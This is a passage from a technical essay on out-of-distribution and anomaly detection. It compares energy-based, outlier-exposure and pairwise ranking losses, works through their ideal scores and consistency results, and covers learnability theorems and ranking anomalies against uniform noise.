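for an ID image x and an outlier y. Before this fine-tuning, the model, which had learned from CIFAR-10, gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, and its AUROC was 15.8%. Afterwards it was 75.8%. The average over eight kinds of OOD data rose from 65.8% to 83.7%. They report no pointwise loss on the same model, so the gain shows the value of outliers rather than of ranking.

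*An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022) applies the same kind of hinge to a robot's camera images and adds it to the usual likelihood loss. A likelihood model is more constrained than most scores because its probabilities must add up to one, so it cannot raise the log-likelihood of every possible image by the same amount. The likelihood loss also keeps the log-likelihoods of ID images from falling along with those of the outliers.

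### Energy and its two levels

A uniform target acts on the softmax probabilities, which lose some of the information in the logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information, based on the energy

E(x) = −T log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

Here T is the softmax temperature. Raising it above 1 made detection worse, so T = 1 from here on. Low energy indicates ID data, so the score is s(x) = −E(x). This score is a smooth version of the largest logit, and the logarithm of MSP is the largest logit minus s(x). In one example, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had almost the same MSP, 1.00 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

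On a trained CIFAR-10 classifier, replacing MSP with the energy score reduced average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. AUROC improved by only one percentage point, and on texture images it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. Cross-entropy tends to raise the scores of ID examples, since it raises the logit of the correct class, but it doesn't set their absolute level. A network could add one number to all the logits of one input, and a different number to all the logits of another, without changing the cross-entropy. A good classifier can therefore have energies that track the density poorly.

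Energy-bounded learning sets the levels directly. It adds the following term to the cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.1:

mean over ID examples of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + mean over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(y))²

The first squared hinge penalises ID examples with energies above m_in, and the second penalises outliers with energies below m_out. m_in has to be lower than m_out to leave a gap between the two groups.

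The paper's main text swaps the candidate values for m_in and m_out, listing −3, −5 and −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, any two inputs with energies between −23 and −5 would incur no penalty, regardless of which had the higher energy. The appendix gives the best values as m_in = −23 for CIFAR-10, m_in = −27 for CIFAR-100 and m_out = −5 for both, which fits the formula.

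In terms of scores, CIFAR-10 examples should reach at least 23 and outliers should stay at or below 5. An ID example at 11.19 then has a penalty of 11.81², or about 139, and an outlier at 7.11 has a penalty of 2.11², or about 4.5. The ID example already scores higher than the outlier, but its score has to roughly double, to 23, before its penalty reaches zero.

In 2020, energy fine-tuning was a clear advance over Outlier Exposure. Average FPR95 fell from 8.53% to 3.32% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.1% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run. The two methods also used different scores, MSP for Outlier Exposure and energy for energy fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from the score rather than the training loss.

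Training on outliers can also interfere with ID classification. *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) argues that both the uniform target and the energy loss conflict with learning the ID classes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, energy fine-tuning had only a small effect on classification error, which fell slightly on CIFAR-10 and rose from 24.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100.

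### One hinge or two

In a footnote, Liu and colleagues report that they also tried a pairwise loss, a single hinge on the difference in energy, max(0, E(x) − E(y) + m). This is the pairwise hinge max(0, m − d) from the previous section. The gap between the ID and outlier energies could be stable, but the energies themselves did not stabilize. Training was more stable with two separate hinges.

The table compares a single hinge with a margin of 18 with the two squared hinges at 23 and 5.

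| ID score | Outlier score | One hinge | Two squared hinges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 123 | 105 | 0 | 10,000 |
| −77 | −95 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 23 | 15 | 10 | 100 |

Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the single hinge. The cross-entropy doesn't fix the level of the scores either, so the combined objective leaves it undetermined.

Training with the pairwise hinge can shift the overall level of the scores, even though the loss depends only on the gap between them. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two features, which are (3, 1) for an ID example and (1, 1) for an outlier. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the hinge changes the weights by 0.1 times the difference between the features, or (0.2, 0). This raises the ID score by 0.6 and the outlier's score by 0.2, so the gap widens by 0.4, as intended, but the overall level also rises. Over many such steps the level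 can change a lot, and the loss has no term to counteract this. Mole-PAIR, the molecular detector in the previous section, adds a penalty on squared scores for this reason.

The footnote gives no numbers, so it doesn't show how far the energies drifted or whether detection got worse. A drift that moves all scores by the same amount would leave AUROC unchanged.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) made a more informative comparison in *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning*. Their classifiers sort short requests to a digital assistant into 150 intents and should reject requests that fit none of them. They trained the classifiers with 100 labelled OOD requests and compared three outlier losses: a term that favours uniform predictions, Liu's two hinges, and a single hinge on the energy difference. The table gives the F1 score (the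 harmonic mean of precision and recall) for OOD requests, in percent.

| Score used for detection | Uniform predictions | Two hinges | One hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 53.9 | 56.9 | 60.0 |
| Local outlier factor | 61.1 | 60.2 | 65.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.8 | 66.4 | 68.7 |

The local outlier factor compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours. The single hinge beat the two hinges with all three scores. It did so again, by 1.5 to 3.9 points, on a version of the dataset with half as many training examples per intent.

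However, none of these detectors uses energy as its score, although both hinge losses act on the energy. The best result, an F1 of 74.1%, combined the single hinge with the energy score, and Wu and colleagues give no matching figure for the two hinges. They also chose each threshold to maximise F1 on validation data that included OOD requests, so the threshold adjusts to any overall shift in the scores. Training with the single hinge did lower the energy scores of both ID and OOD requests, compared with those of the classifier trained without outliers.

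Wu's results favour the difference loss, at least where labelled OOD examples are available to reset the threshold. The training difficulty described in Liu's footnote is a practical concern, but not evidence that the learned order is worse.

### When fixed levels are the problem

Other researchers have the opposite complaint, that the levels in the energy loss need tuning for each task. *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) makes both the level and the weight depend on the outlier, with stronger regularisation for outliers from classes that are common in the auxiliary data.

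Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation*, encountered this problem in datasets where a few classes have most of the examples. On such datasets, detectors tend to mistake the rare classes for OOD data, and the results are sensitive to the energy levels. They address this by normalising within each training batch. For each class, they divide the exponential of each example's logit by the sum of these exponentials over the batch, outliers included. The resulting shares sum to 1 for each class, and an example's score is the sum of its shares over all the classes.

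If every outlier scores 0, the average ID score is the number of classes divided by the number of ID examples in the batch. This average is the level for ID examples and 0 is the level for outliers, so neither needs tuning. With 100 classes and 50 ID examples, for instance, the ID level is 2. Adding the same number to every logit in the batch cancels out in the division, so the raw energies can drift as freely as under a pairwise loss.

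Miao and colleagues combine this loss with a similar one for each class. Compared with Liu's energy loss, the combination raised average AUROC from 76.4% to 77.9% on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, and from 69.4% to 72.0% on an unbalanced version of ImageNet. The gains are modest, but the combination used default levels.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) make the complaint about tuning most directly in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*. LiDAR is a laser scanner that gives a self-driving car a cloud of three-dimensional points, and the detector must decide whether each point belongs to an unexpected object. Good energy levels are hard to choose because a scan can contain millions of ordinary points and only a handful of OOD ones.

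Their network gives each point 2K logits instead of K. The first K are positive logits for the known classes, and the other K are negative logits that represent OOD data. With the sign changed so that a higher score means more in-distribution, the relative energy score is

s(x) = log Σ exp(positive logits) − log Σ exp(negative logits)

A softmax over all 2K logits divides the probability between the two groups, and s(x) is the logarithm of the positive group's share divided by the negative group's share. The training loss is

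mean over ID points of log(1 + exp(−s(x))) + ω · mean over outliers of log(1 + exp(s(y)))

The loss is pointwise because each term contains the score of a single point. The word "relative" might still suggest a ranking loss, as might the function log(1 + exp(−t)), which also appears in the pairwise logistic loss. But the difference here is between two groups of outputs for the same point. Adding a constant to all 2K logits does not change the loss, but adding one to every point's score does. A score of zero is a fixed level at which the two groups of logits have equal probability.

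This removes the two energy levels but keeps the weight ω, which Li, Xiang and colleagues set to 100 because outliers are so rare. The weight also affects the level, since multiplying ω by 100 lowers every point's best possible score by log 100, or about 4.6, without changing the order of the points.

For outliers, they take a random patch of road in a scan, pull its points together and raise them to form an object-like lump. The ablation on the STU benchmark, which contains road hazards such as buckets and chairs, trained several losses on these same outliers:

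| Loss | AUROC | False alarms | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hinges on energy | 95.8% | 20.7% | 5.3% |
| VOS | 95.7% | 25.1% | 9.8% |
| Dual energy | 96.5% | 19.5% | 5.9% |
| Relative energy | 97.9% | 9.6% | 10.7% |

The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary points that a detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD points. VOS also uses a logistic loss but applies it to an energy without negative logits, so the extra logits probably account for much of the improvement. The table includes only one setting of the two-hinge loss, so it doesn't show how much the loss would have gained from better tuning.

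On the STU test set, relative energy had an AUROC of 96.3%, compared with 86.7% for an ensemble of three networks trained without outliers. On SemanticKITTI, another collection of driving scans, it reached 96.8%, compared with 93.2% for the best competing method. Average precision on the STU test set was still only 10.2%, because the hazards are so rare. The training also made the network worse at segmenting known objects, with a standard measure falling from 52.7 to 49.0 on STU and from 60.7 to 59.1 on SemanticKITTI. Training only the new OOD branch avoided that loss but reduced AUROC on the STU validation set from 97.9% to 94.4%.

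### Softer targets for outliers

The uniform target of Outlier Exposure also sets a fixed confidence level, and it treats all known classes alike. A school bus looks much more like a truck than a cat, but a classifier trained with this target should give it the same probability of being either. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that this flattens the predictions too much and loses useful information about how outliers relate to the known classes.

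AOE, short for Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure, instead uses a softened copy of the network's own prediction as the target for each outlier. If z is the outlier's logits, the target is softmax(z/T), where T is a softmax temperature that the method learns during training. The outlier term has two parts:

D(softmax(z/T), U) + D(softmax(z), softmax(z/T))

where D is a measure of distance between distributions, such as KL. The first part draws the softened prediction towards the uniform distribution, and the second draws the original prediction towards the softened one.

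Suppose an outlier has logits of 4 for truck, 2 for car and 0 for cat. The network's probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%, and AOE's softened target at T = 2 is 67%, 24% and 9%. If the target stays fixed during the update, the gradient on the truck logit is 0.87 − 0.67 = 0.20, compared with 0.87 − 0.33 = 0.53 for a uniform target. AOE's target also keeps truck ahead of cat. But it is always flatter than the prediction unless the prediction is already uniform, so training still moves outliers towards equal probability for every class. AOE is therefore still an absolute confidence objective.

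Wan and colleagues tested two ways of learning the temperature T. The first trains T and the network together. The second alternates between them and chooses T only to bring the softened prediction closer to uniform. Raising T always does this, so the alternating version has no best finite temperature. In practice, the learning rate and a maximum of 10 limit how far T rises. In joint training, the second part of the loss pushes T back down.

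The results below are FPR95 percentages on OpenOOD v1.5, a standard benchmark. Each cell gives the near-OOD result, then the far-OOD result. T2FNorm is a training method that uses no outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2 / 31.7 | 54.8 / 58.7 | 54.8 / 35.4 |
| T2FNorm | 26.5 / 12.8 | 58.5 / 51.3 | 55.7 / 25.3 |
| Outlier Exposure | 19.8 / 13.1 | 30.7 / 54.8 | 52.6 / 35.2 |
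| AOE, joint version | 17.4 / 10.6 | 30.1 / 46.1 | 50.8 / 33.1 |

AOE improves on Outlier Exposure in every column, with the largest gain on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100. Not all of that gain comes from preserving relations between classes. Random soft labels, which contain no such relations, reduced FPR95 there from 54.8% to about 50%, although the results varied considerably between runs. The starting value of T also significantly affected performance, so it still needs tuning even though the temperature is learned. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that AOE helps less when the outliers are unlike any of the known classes, because its targets are then nearly uniform anyway.

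Training on outliers cuts the error of MSP on near-OOD data by roughly half or more on the two CIFAR datasets. One reason may be that the auxiliary outliers and one of the near-OOD test sets both come from ImageNet, though from different classes. The benefit is much smaller on ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes and larger images. Averaged over near and far OOD data, FPR95 there is 45.1% for MSP, 43.9% for Outlier Exposure and 42.0% for AOE. T2FNorm reaches 40.5% without any outliers, and its advantage comes entirely from far-OOD data.

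The comparison includes neither a pairwise loss nor Liu's energy fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether energy training would still beat Outlier Exposure by a wide margin on this benchmark, as it did in 2020, or whether a ranking loss would do better with the same outliers.

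## When the two kinds of training learn the same order

One way to compare the losses without experimental noise is to work out the score each would produce with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. If two losses give the same order under those conditions, any difference between them in practice must come from the data, the network or the training procedure.

### The two ideal scores

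Start with the pairwise logistic loss L at temperature T, and take any two inputs u and v. Some training pairs consist of exactly these two. In a share of them proportional to p(u)q(v), u is the ID example and v the outlier. In a share proportional to p(v)q(u), the roles are reversed. With d = s(u) − s(v), these pairs contribute

p(u)q(v) · L(d) + p(v)q(u) · L(−d)

to the expected loss. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

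L′(−d) / L′(d) = p(u)q(v) / (p(v)q(u))

For the logistic loss the left side equals exp(d/T), so the best gap between the two scores is

d = T · log(p(u)/q(u)) − T · log(p(v)/q(v))

For any constant c, the score s(x) = T · log(p(x)/q(x)) + c produces this gap for every pair at once, so it minimises the whole loss. *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking*, by Uematsu and Lee, proves the result for every convex, decreasing loss whose two slopes have an exponential ratio of this kind. The exponential loss is another example, and its ideal score is half the log density ratio.

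Now take an ordinary classifier that learns to tell ID examples from outliers, one example at a time, with the pointwise logistic loss. If a share π of the training examples are ID, the expected loss at an input x is

πp(x) · log(1 + exp(−s)) + (1 − π)q(x) · log(1 + exp(s))

and it is lowest at

s(x) = log(p(x)/q(x)) + log(π/(1 − π))

The last term is zero when ID examples and outliers are equally common, and about 4.6 when there are 99 ID examples for every outlier. It is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the order.

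The two ideal scores therefore differ only by a positive factor and a constant. The pairwise loss does not determine the constant, while the classifier's constant depends on the mix of ID and OOD examples in its training data. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) calls two scores equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every choice of ID and OOD distributions. It proves that this happens only when one score is a strictly increasing function of the other. The proof uses distributions that each consist of a single input. The AUROC is then 1, ½ or 0, depending on which input scores higher or whether they tie, so two scores with the same AUROC for every pair of inputs must rank all inputs in the same order. By this definition, the pairwise logistic loss and the ID-versus-OOD classifier have equivalent ideal scores.

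### Which pairwise losses find the best order

The logistic loss works because its best gaps add up. If u should score 1 above v, and v should score 2 above w, then u should score 3 above w, and a single score can satisfy all three requirements. Most pairwise losses lack this property. The plain hinge max(0, 1 − d) has a best gap of exactly 1 for any two inputs with different density ratios, however much those ratios differ. Three inputs cannot all be 1 apart, so the score that minimizes the hinge loss must miss at least one of these gaps, and it can give two of the inputs the same value.

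Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, prove this with a case of three inputs. Suppose the inputs are equally common and their probabilities of being ID are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.65, which meet the paper's conditions. Leaving out constant factors and terms, the expected hinge loss is 1.17 for the correctly ordered scores 0, 1 and 2, but 1.13, the lowest possible, for the scores 0, 0 and 1. Minimizing the expected hinge loss therefore ties the first two inputs, which lowers AUROC from 0.611 to 0.589, and more data would not help.

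Gao and Zhou call a pairwise loss consistent if minimizing its expected value always maximizes AUROC. They prove that a loss ℓ(d) is consistent if it is convex, differentiable and never increasing, with a negative slope at d = 0. The logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses all qualify. The plain hinge is not consistent because of its kink at d = 1, but smoothing the kink even slightly makes it consistent.

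The theorem doesn't cover the other two losses in the earlier table, because the squared loss increases again beyond d = 1 and the sigmoid loss isn't convex. Both still lead to the best order. The expected squared loss splits into two variances and a term for the means, and minimising it gives a score that is a linear function of p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which rises with the density ratio. The sigmoid loss is symmetric, so each pair's expected loss falls as the gap widens in the right direction. Scores equal to log(p/q) times a growing factor approach the minimum for all pairs at once.

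When the ID and OOD distributions do not overlap, driving even the hinge loss to zero produces a perfect order, because the share of wrongly ordered pairs is at most the average loss. Auxiliary outliers from clearly different classes overlap little with the ID data, which may be why the single hinge still worked well for Wu and colleagues.

### Why pointwise losses can be enough

A dataset contains far more pairs than examples. *Bipartite Ranking through Minimization of Univariate Loss* (Kotłowski, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier, 2011) addresses what the pairs add in bipartite ranking, the general task of ranking one group of examples above another.

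Training a classifier only for accuracy doesn't ensure that it ranks inputs correctly. To be as accurate as possible, it only has to separate inputs that are more likely to be ID from those that are more likely to be OOD, so it can give the same output to inputs with ID probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95. A loss that makes the score track the probability itself avoids this problem. Kotłowski and colleagues prove that if the pointwise logistic loss, with both groups weighted equally, is within ε of its minimum, then AUROC is within 2√ε of its maximum. Gao and Zhou prove a bound with the same form and constant for the pairwise logistic loss, so the bounds are no reason to prefer pairwise training. Both are loose, since an excess loss of 0.01 still allows AUROC to be 0.2 below its maximum.

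*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) extends the result to a broader class of losses and removes the need for equal weighting. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one, and the proof uses a somewhat stricter version of this condition. The logistic, exponential, squared and squared hinge losses satisfy the stricter version in their pointwise forms. Ranking inputs by their true probability of being ID gives the best possible order, so a good estimate of that probability gives a good order.

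For the exponential loss, the two kinds of training agree even on a finite dataset. The average pairwise loss factorises:

mean of exp(−(s(x) − s(y))) = A · B

where A is the mean of exp(−s(x)) over ID examples and B is the mean of exp(s(y)) over outliers. The pointwise loss is πA + (1 − π)B. If the model can add a constant to all its scores, choosing the best constant reduces the pointwise loss to

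2√(π(1 − π) · A · B)

which is lowest exactly when A · B is. Kotłowski and colleagues derive this formula to show that reweighting the two groups has no effect on the order. It also explains a result about two well-known algorithms that build a score from many simple rules. AdaBoost minimises the pointwise exponential loss and RankBoost the pairwise one, and Gao and Zhou prove that with unlimited data both reach the best AUROC and, once RankBoost has a suitable threshold, the best accuracy.

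### Energy training and the confidence loss

The absolute confidence objectives of the previous section are also pointwise, but they do not all learn this order. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that energy-bounded learning does, while the confidence loss does not.

Let η(x) be the probability that a training input x is ID rather than an outlier. For a given mix of training data, η(x) rises with the density ratio. With Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 levels, the energy loss pulls the score towards 23 with weight η and towards 5 with weight 1 − η. Since both penalties are squared, the best score is the weighted average

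s(x) = 23η(x) + 5(1 − η(x)) = 5 + 18η(x)

The cross-entropy term doesn't interfere, because it doesn't constrain the level of the energy. The ideal energy score is a linear function of η(x), so it ranks inputs in the same order as the density ratio.

The confidence loss asks for the correct class when x is ID and for equal probabilities when it is an outlier. If the same x can be either, the best prediction is the average of these targets. With K classes, the ideal probability of class k is

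η(x) · P(k | x, ID) + (1 − η(x)) / K

The detection score is the largest of these probabilities. It depends both on η(x) and on how sure one can be of the class of an ID input.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, and ID examples and outliers are equally common. Input A is ID with probability 0.9, and if it is ID, its more likely class has probability 0.6. Input B is ID with probability 0.6, and if it is ID, its more likely class has probability 0.95.

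| Ideal score | Input A | Input B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic loss, T = 1, c = 0 | 2.20 | 0.41 | A |
| ID-versus-OOD classifier, as a probability | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| Energy with levels 23 and 5 | 21.2 | 15.8 | A |
| Confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.77 | B |

A is much more likely to be ID, but the confidence loss ranks B first because B's class is clearer. Li and colleagues objected that MSP measures doubt about which known label applies, and this problem remains after training on outliers. If every ID input had an unambiguous class, the confidence score would depend only on η(x) and the order would be right.

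The weight β of the outlier term can also change this order, whereas in an ID-versus-OOD classifier such a weight shifts the scores without changing their order. With β = 100, the ideal scores of A and B are 0.508 and 0.507, so A again ranks slightly above B.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give a case in which the information disappears entirely. A classifier sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. Half show the national side, and half show the common side, which is the same for every country. The training outliers are poker chips. For a common side, the best class prediction is equal probability for every country, which is also the target for a poker chip. Common sides and chips therefore get the same score, although they are easy to tell apart. The AUROC is 0.75, and a threshold that accepts 95% of the coins also accepts every chip.

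The cause is that the confidence loss has no output for whether an input is ID, so the class probabilities have to indicate this. Treating examples separately isn't the cause, since the energy loss does that too.

Adding a "background" class for outliers to the K known classes provides such an output. One minus the probability of the background class is η(x), which has the ideal order. Another possible score is the largest probability among the known classes, which equals η(x) times the top class probability. This score is 0.54 for A and 0.57 for B, so it also reverses them. It does separate the coins from the chips, because a common side has a probability of 1/K for each country, while a chip has almost none for any country.

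### What happened when the methods were trained alike

To test how much these differences matter, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained several detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the same auxiliary outliers, almost nine million pictures from OpenImages. Most shared the same network design and 100-epoch schedule. The energy detector instead started from a trained classifier and was fine-tuned for 10 epochs. One detector, called "shared" below, is a single network with K outputs for the classes and one more for ID versus OOD.

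The FPR95 columns give averages over seven OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, ranging from random noise to house numbers and faces. The detectors had not trained on any of these datasets. The last two columns give the AUROC when the OOD data come from the other CIFAR dataset, a near-OOD test. All figures are percentages.

| Detector and score | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
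|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 53.0 | 67.6 | 89.6 | 76.1 |
| Shared, ID-versus-OOD output | 19.6 | 31.9 | 68.3 | 47.8 |
| Background class, η(x) | 18.8 | 31.1 | 79.6 | 60.5 |
| Energy | 18.6 | 35.9 | 76.9 | 71.1 |
| Outlier Exposure | 15.2 | 35.0 | 90.0 | 76.0 |
| Background class, product | 16.5 | 33.3 | 90.5 | 74.9 |
| Shared, product | 16.0 | 33.0 | 89.7 | 75.5 |

The methods that train on outliers have similar average FPR95, far lower than MSP's. Across five combinations of datasets, every version of Outlier Exposure, the background class, and the shared network's ID-versus-OOD and product scores averaged between 18.4% and 19.6%, compared with 60.8% for MSP. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that the differences between the outlier-trained methods are minor and that none is always best.

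I think the near-OOD columns deserve more attention than they get in that conclusion. The three scores that would ideally rank inputs by the density ratio do worst there, and all three do worse than MSP trained without any outliers. For CIFAR-100, the shared network's ID-versus-OOD output is slightly worse than random guessing. The scores that mix in the classifier's confidence are inferior in theory but still do well on near-OOD data.

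The theory doesn't rule this out, because the order it identifies as best is best only for outliers like those used in training. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that has since been withdrawn, so a network trained to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages may well score CIFAR-100 images as in-distribution. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images for the outliers instead, the shared network's ID-versus-OOD output and Outlier Exposure both had a near-OOD AUROC of 94.8% for CIFAR-10.

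None of these detectors used a pairwise loss. Since the pairwise logistic loss has the same ideal order as the ID-versus-OOD output, it would probably have the same weakness with the same outliers, unless its score also included the classifier's confidence.

### What can still separate them

The equivalence can fail in real training, where the data is finite and the model is limited. Suppose that the score is w · x, with one adjustable number w and no constant. All the ID examples have x = 3, all the outliers have x = 2, and there are twice as many outliers. Any positive w gives a perfect order, and training with the pairwise logistic loss finds one. Training with the pointwise logistic loss gives a negative w, which ranks every outlier above every ID example, because lowering the scores of the more numerous outliers reduces the loss more than raising the scores of the ID examples. Adding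 a constant to the model fixes this, and practically every neural network has one, but the example shows that training with a pointwise loss can make the order worse to get the levels right.

With larger networks it is harder to predict which loss will do better. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that a method may approach its ideal score extremely slowly, and that each method can favour some solutions over others for reasons the theory does not cover. A flexible network can also separate the training data by an irrelevant detail. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that when the ID images and the outliers had been resized by different methods, their ID-versus-OOD classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but failed on new OOD data. A pairwise loss does not prevent this, because the same detail puts every training pair in the right order.

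Sharing a network with a classifier can improve OOD detection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the ID-versus-OOD classifier as a separate network, its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 23.5%, compared with 19.6% when it shared all but the last layer with the class predictions. Sharing also lowered the FPR95 of the class predictions' MSP from 53.0% to 29.3%, although the class predictions' part of the loss included no outliers. On CIFAR-100, the MSP's FPR95 fell only from 67.6% to 67.2%. A comparison between a pairwise and a pointwise loss can therefore mislead if only one of the two detectors shares its features with a classifier.

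The largest differences appear when the test outliers are unlike the training ones. The target score in training is p(x)/q(x), where q is the density of the auxiliary outliers. If the test outliers have a different density q′, the best order is by p(x)/q′(x), and neither kind of loss provides any information about q′.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested an extreme case by using house numbers from SVHN as the only outliers for CIFAR-10. The shared network's ID-versus-OOD output separated new house numbers from CIFAR-10 perfectly. Its AUROC averaged only 58.5% on seven other kinds of OOD data and was 37.3%, well below chance, on pictures of classrooms. Multiplying the output by the classifier's confidence raised the average to 90.2%. They therefore recommend the product, from either a background class or a shared network, as the safest choice when the OOD data are unknown.

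### When OOD detection is learnable at all

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies whether any training method that sees only ID examples is sure to work when future OOD inputs can come from anywhere. The paper fixes a family of possible scores and a collection of possible combinations of ID and OOD distributions. Detection is learnable under AUROC if some algorithm's expected AUROC approaches the best in the family as the number of ID examples grows, at a rate that holds for every combination in the collection.

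AUROC does not depend on the share of inputs that are OOD, so an algorithm that succeeds under this definition at one share succeeds at all of them. The average loss from wrong decisions changes with the share, which the algorithm cannot learn from ID examples, so Fang and colleagues have to treat that measure separately.

Their first impossibility theorem for AUROC applies when every combination of distributions is allowed. Detection is then not learnable if the family of scores contains two that put some pair of inputs in opposite orders, as any useful family does. For example, suppose that ID inputs are u half the time and v half the time, and that OOD inputs are all u in one world and all v in another. The best AUROC in each world is 0.75, which requires ranking v above u in the first and u above v in the second. The ID examples follow the same distribution in both worlds, so the algorithm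 cannot determine the right order from them, however many it has. Either order gives an AUROC of 0.25 in one of the worlds, and tying the two inputs gives 0.5 in both.

This case relies on overlap, since the same input can be ID or OOD. The second theorem removes the overlap and still finds that learning can be impossible. It applies to families that can rank any chosen input below all others. It measures the flexibility of a family by its VC dimension d, the largest number of comparisons between inputs that the family can decide in every possible combination of ways. If d is finite and there are at least

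(28d + 14) · log(14d + 7)

possible inputs, detection is not learnable. For d = 10, about 1,500 possible inputs are enough. In ordinary classification a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning is possible. Here it doesn't, because the OOD inputs may be concentrated wherever the learned score happens to be wrong.

Fang and colleagues also prove that when ID and OOD inputs never overlap, some fully connected network design makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but I don't think the result helps much in practice. The number of possible 32 by 32 colour images has about 7,400 digits, and the network would have to be large enough to rank them perfectly for every possible division into ID and OOD.

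Restricting the OOD data helps more. One theorem shows that a family of scores with finite VC dimension can succeed if some score in the family ranks every allowed combination perfectly, and if the ID and OOD data together cover the input space without very dense or very sparse regions. The coverage condition prevents the OOD inputs from all gathering in one small spot that the detector gets wrong. Detection can also be learnable when every OOD input is at least some fixed distance from the ID data, which is how Fang and colleagues define far-OOD detection. Near-OOD data may overlap with the ID data, in which case the impossibility results can apply. Fang and colleagues leave open the question of when near-OOD detection is feasible.

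These theorems don't cover training with auxiliary outliers, because outliers give the algorithm some information about OOD inputs. How much they help depends on their source. In the case of u and v, if the training outliers came from a third kind of input, the algorithm would still be unable to choose between the two orders, whether its loss compared pairs or set absolute confidence levels.

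## Ranking anomalies with few labels or none

The detectors in the last two sections learned from auxiliary outliers, sometimes millions of them. Someone looking for fraudulent payments or failing machines may have only a large set of mostly normal records, perhaps with a few dozen confirmed anomalies. Researchers have treated anomaly detection as ranking both with and without those confirmed anomalies. Normal data replace ID data here, so a higher score means a more normal record.

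### Ranking against uniform noise

Without any anomalies to learn from, a natural rule is to rank a point as more anomalous when the density p(x) of normal data around it is lower. Estimating a density in many dimensions is hard, but a detector only needs to order points by density. Clémençon and Robbiano (2014) proved in *Anomaly Ranking as Supervised Bipartite Ranking* that if the normal data lie in a bounded region, this ordering is equivalent to ranking the data above uniform noise from the same region.

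Uniform noise over a region of volume V has density 1/V, so the ratio of the normal data's density p(x) to the noise density is V · p(x). Ranking points by this ratio best separates the two groups, and because V is constant, it gives the same order as ranking by p(x). We can therefore train a ranking loss on pairs of normal points and randomly generated noise points.

Clémençon and Robbiano judge a score by its mass-volume curve. For each share α of the normal data, let t be the threshold that accepts exactly that share. Then

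MV(α) = volume of the region where s(x) ≥ t

A lower curve is better because the detector covers the same share of normal data with a smaller region, leaving more space where it can detect anomalies. Under mild conditions, the density and any strictly increasing function of it have the lowest possible curve at every α.

If the whole region has volume 1, the accepted volume equals the share of uniform noise that the detector accepts. The mass-volume curve is then the ROC curve with its axes swapped. Its height at α = 0.95 is the FPR95 against noise, and the area under it is 1 − AUROC.

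Suppose the normal data are single numbers between 0 and 1, with a density of 2(1 − x), which falls from 2 at one end to 0 at the other. The smallest region that holds 95% of the data runs from 0 to 0.78, so MV(0.95) is 0.78. Scoring by density gives an area under the MV curve of 1/3 and an AUROC of 2/3. No score can do better, because much of the noise lands where normal data are common.

A weakness of ranking against uniform noise is that the order depends on the scale used to record the data. In the same example, if someone records 1 − (1 − x)² instead of x, the data become uniform between 0 and 1. Every point then has the same density and the order disappears, although the new numbers carry exactly the same information.

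### Rank statistics

Limnios, Noiry and Clémençon (2021), in *Learning to Rank Anomalies*, turn the area under the mass-volume curve into a training objective. They pool n normal points with m noise points, rank them all from the lowest score to the highest, and add up the ranks of the normal points. This rank sum, an old statistic for comparing two samples, equals

nm · AUROC + n(n + 1)/2

In the five-score example from the first section, the ID inputs have ranks 5, 4 and 2, which add up to 11. The formula gives 6 · 5/6 + 6, which is also 11.

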